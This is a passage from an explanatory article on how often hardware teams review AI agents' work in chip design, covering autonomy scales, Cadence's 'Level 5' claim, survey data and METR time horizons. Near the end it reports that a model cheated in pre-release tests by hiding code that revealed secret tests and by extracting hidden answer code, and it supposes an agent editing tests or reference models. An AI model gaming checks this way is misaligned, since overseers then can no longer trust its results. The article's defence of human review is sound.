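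In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating a system separately on how it gathers information, analyses it, makes decisions and carries them out. A hardware team could let an agent collect datasheets and run simulations at level 8 but keep its orders for parts at level 5.

### Cadence's Level 5

Chip-tool vendors now use autonomy levels in their marketing. At the Computex trade show in June 2026, Cadence announced that its ChipStack agent had reached "Level 5 autonomy". According to Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*, the agent interprets specifications, writes RTL, plans and runs the verification, and decides what to do next from the results. Cadence said the agent could cut a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day.

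The same announcement says that engineers can "inspect, guide and collaborate as needed". A month later, Cadence called the arrangement "supervised autonomy, not a switch you flip and walk away from". On the best-known scale for self-driving cars, Level 5 is the top level and means that a car drives itself anywhere without supervision. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 5 means that the computer does nothing without approval. Cadence's agent as a whole fits neither description, because its verification work is at about level 7 or 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while an engineer must review decisions that affect tape-out, which puts those decisions at level 5.

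Cadence's two statements are compatible if "Level 5" describes only the verification work. But then a customer can't tell from the label which actions need a person's approval. Electronic Specifier's report doesn't define the four lower levels either. A customer should ask which actions the agent can take without approval, what it reports without being asked, and how an engineer can stop it.

The announcement also gives no figure for errors that the agent missed. A verification loop 40 times faster is valuable if it finds the same bugs as before. A customer can check this by running the agent on a finished design whose bugs are known. Cadence planned to offer the new capabilities to early-access customers in the second half of 2026, so few companies can have used them for long.

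The seven specialised agents in Synopsys's Autopilot platform work alongside customers' own models and agents (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). A team that mixes agents in this way should log which one took each step, or a reliable agent's good results will mask a poor agent's errors.

### How widely chip teams use AI

A team with a short record of its own may find little industry experience with broad AI use to rely on. The 2026 survey by Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group was the first in its series to ask about AI in verification. Of the 604 participants, 82.8% said they used AI beyond evaluations and pilot projects, but only 9.0%, or about 54 people, described it as broadly integrated across their verification work, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*.

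The survey's definition of AI covered everything from established machine learning and optimisation methods to generative AI. A team that has used statistics for years to choose which simulations to run could count as a user, as could a team whose agent plans and runs the whole verification. The 82.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many teams let agents work unattended.

Participants used AI mostly to find the causes of failures, generate testbenches and tests, and analyse coverage. Finding causes is fairly safe, because an engineer can check a proposed cause by fixing it and rerunning the simulation. Generating tests is riskier if the same agent also wrote the design.

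The main barriers participants named were integration with existing tools, data availability and quality, and trust in the results or the ability to explain them; cost was not among them. A team's own records of errors, including those that got past its checks, would help with trust, but Verification Academy's summary gives no error rates that other teams could use.

### Why a time horizon is not a review interval

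The best-known public measure of what agents can do comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

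The 27 hours are a person's working time, so they don't show that an agent can work that long between reviews. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 27 hours are also based on people who were new to each project, so an engineer who already knows the design might need much less time.

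A 50% success rate is also an arbitrary basis for choosing a review interval. An agent that makes an undetected error in 1% of its steps has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without one. With the times in the earlier example, reviewing every 69 steps would add 1.9 minutes of overhead per step, compared with 1.3 minutes at the best interval. The best interval depends on how long a review and a redone step take, and the horizon doesn't account for either.

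For a commitment such as a fabrication order, even 99% success might be too low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. However, METR fits a logistic curve that allows a rough estimate. In this curve, the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of the task length rises. If a model had a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, the curve would put its 99% horizon at about eight minutes.

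The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR (2026) wrote in a March note on its modelling that its choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a team shouldn't assume that doubling the horizon always means the same improvement.

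The tasks are also unlike much hardware work. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the answers. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that require judgment, such as designing new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Choosing a chip's architecture is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a failed test, so teams should expect to loosen the checks on debugging first.

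Agents' success rates can differ widely between kinds of task, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of multi-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

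*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's estimate of the 80% horizon for its own work with an extrapolation from METR's results. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes. The ratio fell to 33 when Naam compared the same models on both sides. The exact gap depends on such choices, and some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even a ratio of 33, however, is far too large for a team to set its review interval from a public chart.

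General rankings have the same limitation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index. Public results can help a team choose which model to try, but the team should still start with a short interval between checks.

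### When the record starts again

A record applies only to the conditions that produced it. When one of those conditions changes, the team should return to its starting interval between checks for the affected work.

| Change | Figures to measure again | Figures that mostly still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent's error rate on every type of task | How long reviewers need to prepare |
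| New or updated design tool | How many errors the tool's checks catch | Error rates for work that doesn't use the tool |
| New manufacturing process or board factory | Errors in layout, timing and rule checks | Errors in RTL or schematics |
| New type of design | Error rates and reviewers' detection rates for that type | Records for types the team still makes |

Starting again with a new model makes sense even though it is usually better than the old one, because it can behave in ways that its predecessor didn't. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that the instructions in the test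 can affect how often a model cheats.

If a hardware team's previous AI model never edited the reference model or the tests, the team could not tell from its records that a new one might. Such edits would also make the automated checks less trustworthy just when the team was relying on them to justify a longer interval between human checks.

Starting again adds little time by comparison. Suppose the new model makes undetected errors in only 0.25% of its steps, so a review every 44 steps would be enough, but the team goes back to reviewing every 22. This adds about three hours over 1,000 steps.

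The team can shorten this period by giving the new model tasks that the old one has already finished and whose errors are known. The team has to remove the old solutions from the files first, or the new model may copy them. It can also keep using the old model until the current project is finished, if the supplier allows this. Some suppliers update their models without much notice, so software should log the model version with every run.

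A team should tighten the checks if errors increase, even if the model hasn't changed. At an error rate of 0.25% per step and 44 steps between reviews, ten reviews should turn up about one error. Four or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so a team that finds four should halve the interval at once and investigate afterwards. If the errors were just bad luck, the team will have spent a few extra hours on review.

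An error that reaches fabrication calls for a narrower response. The team should trace which checks the error passed, search its other unfinished designs for the same mistake, and add a check that would have caught it. It should also review that type of task more often until the new check has a track record. Other work needs more frequent review only if it depends on a check that the error got past.
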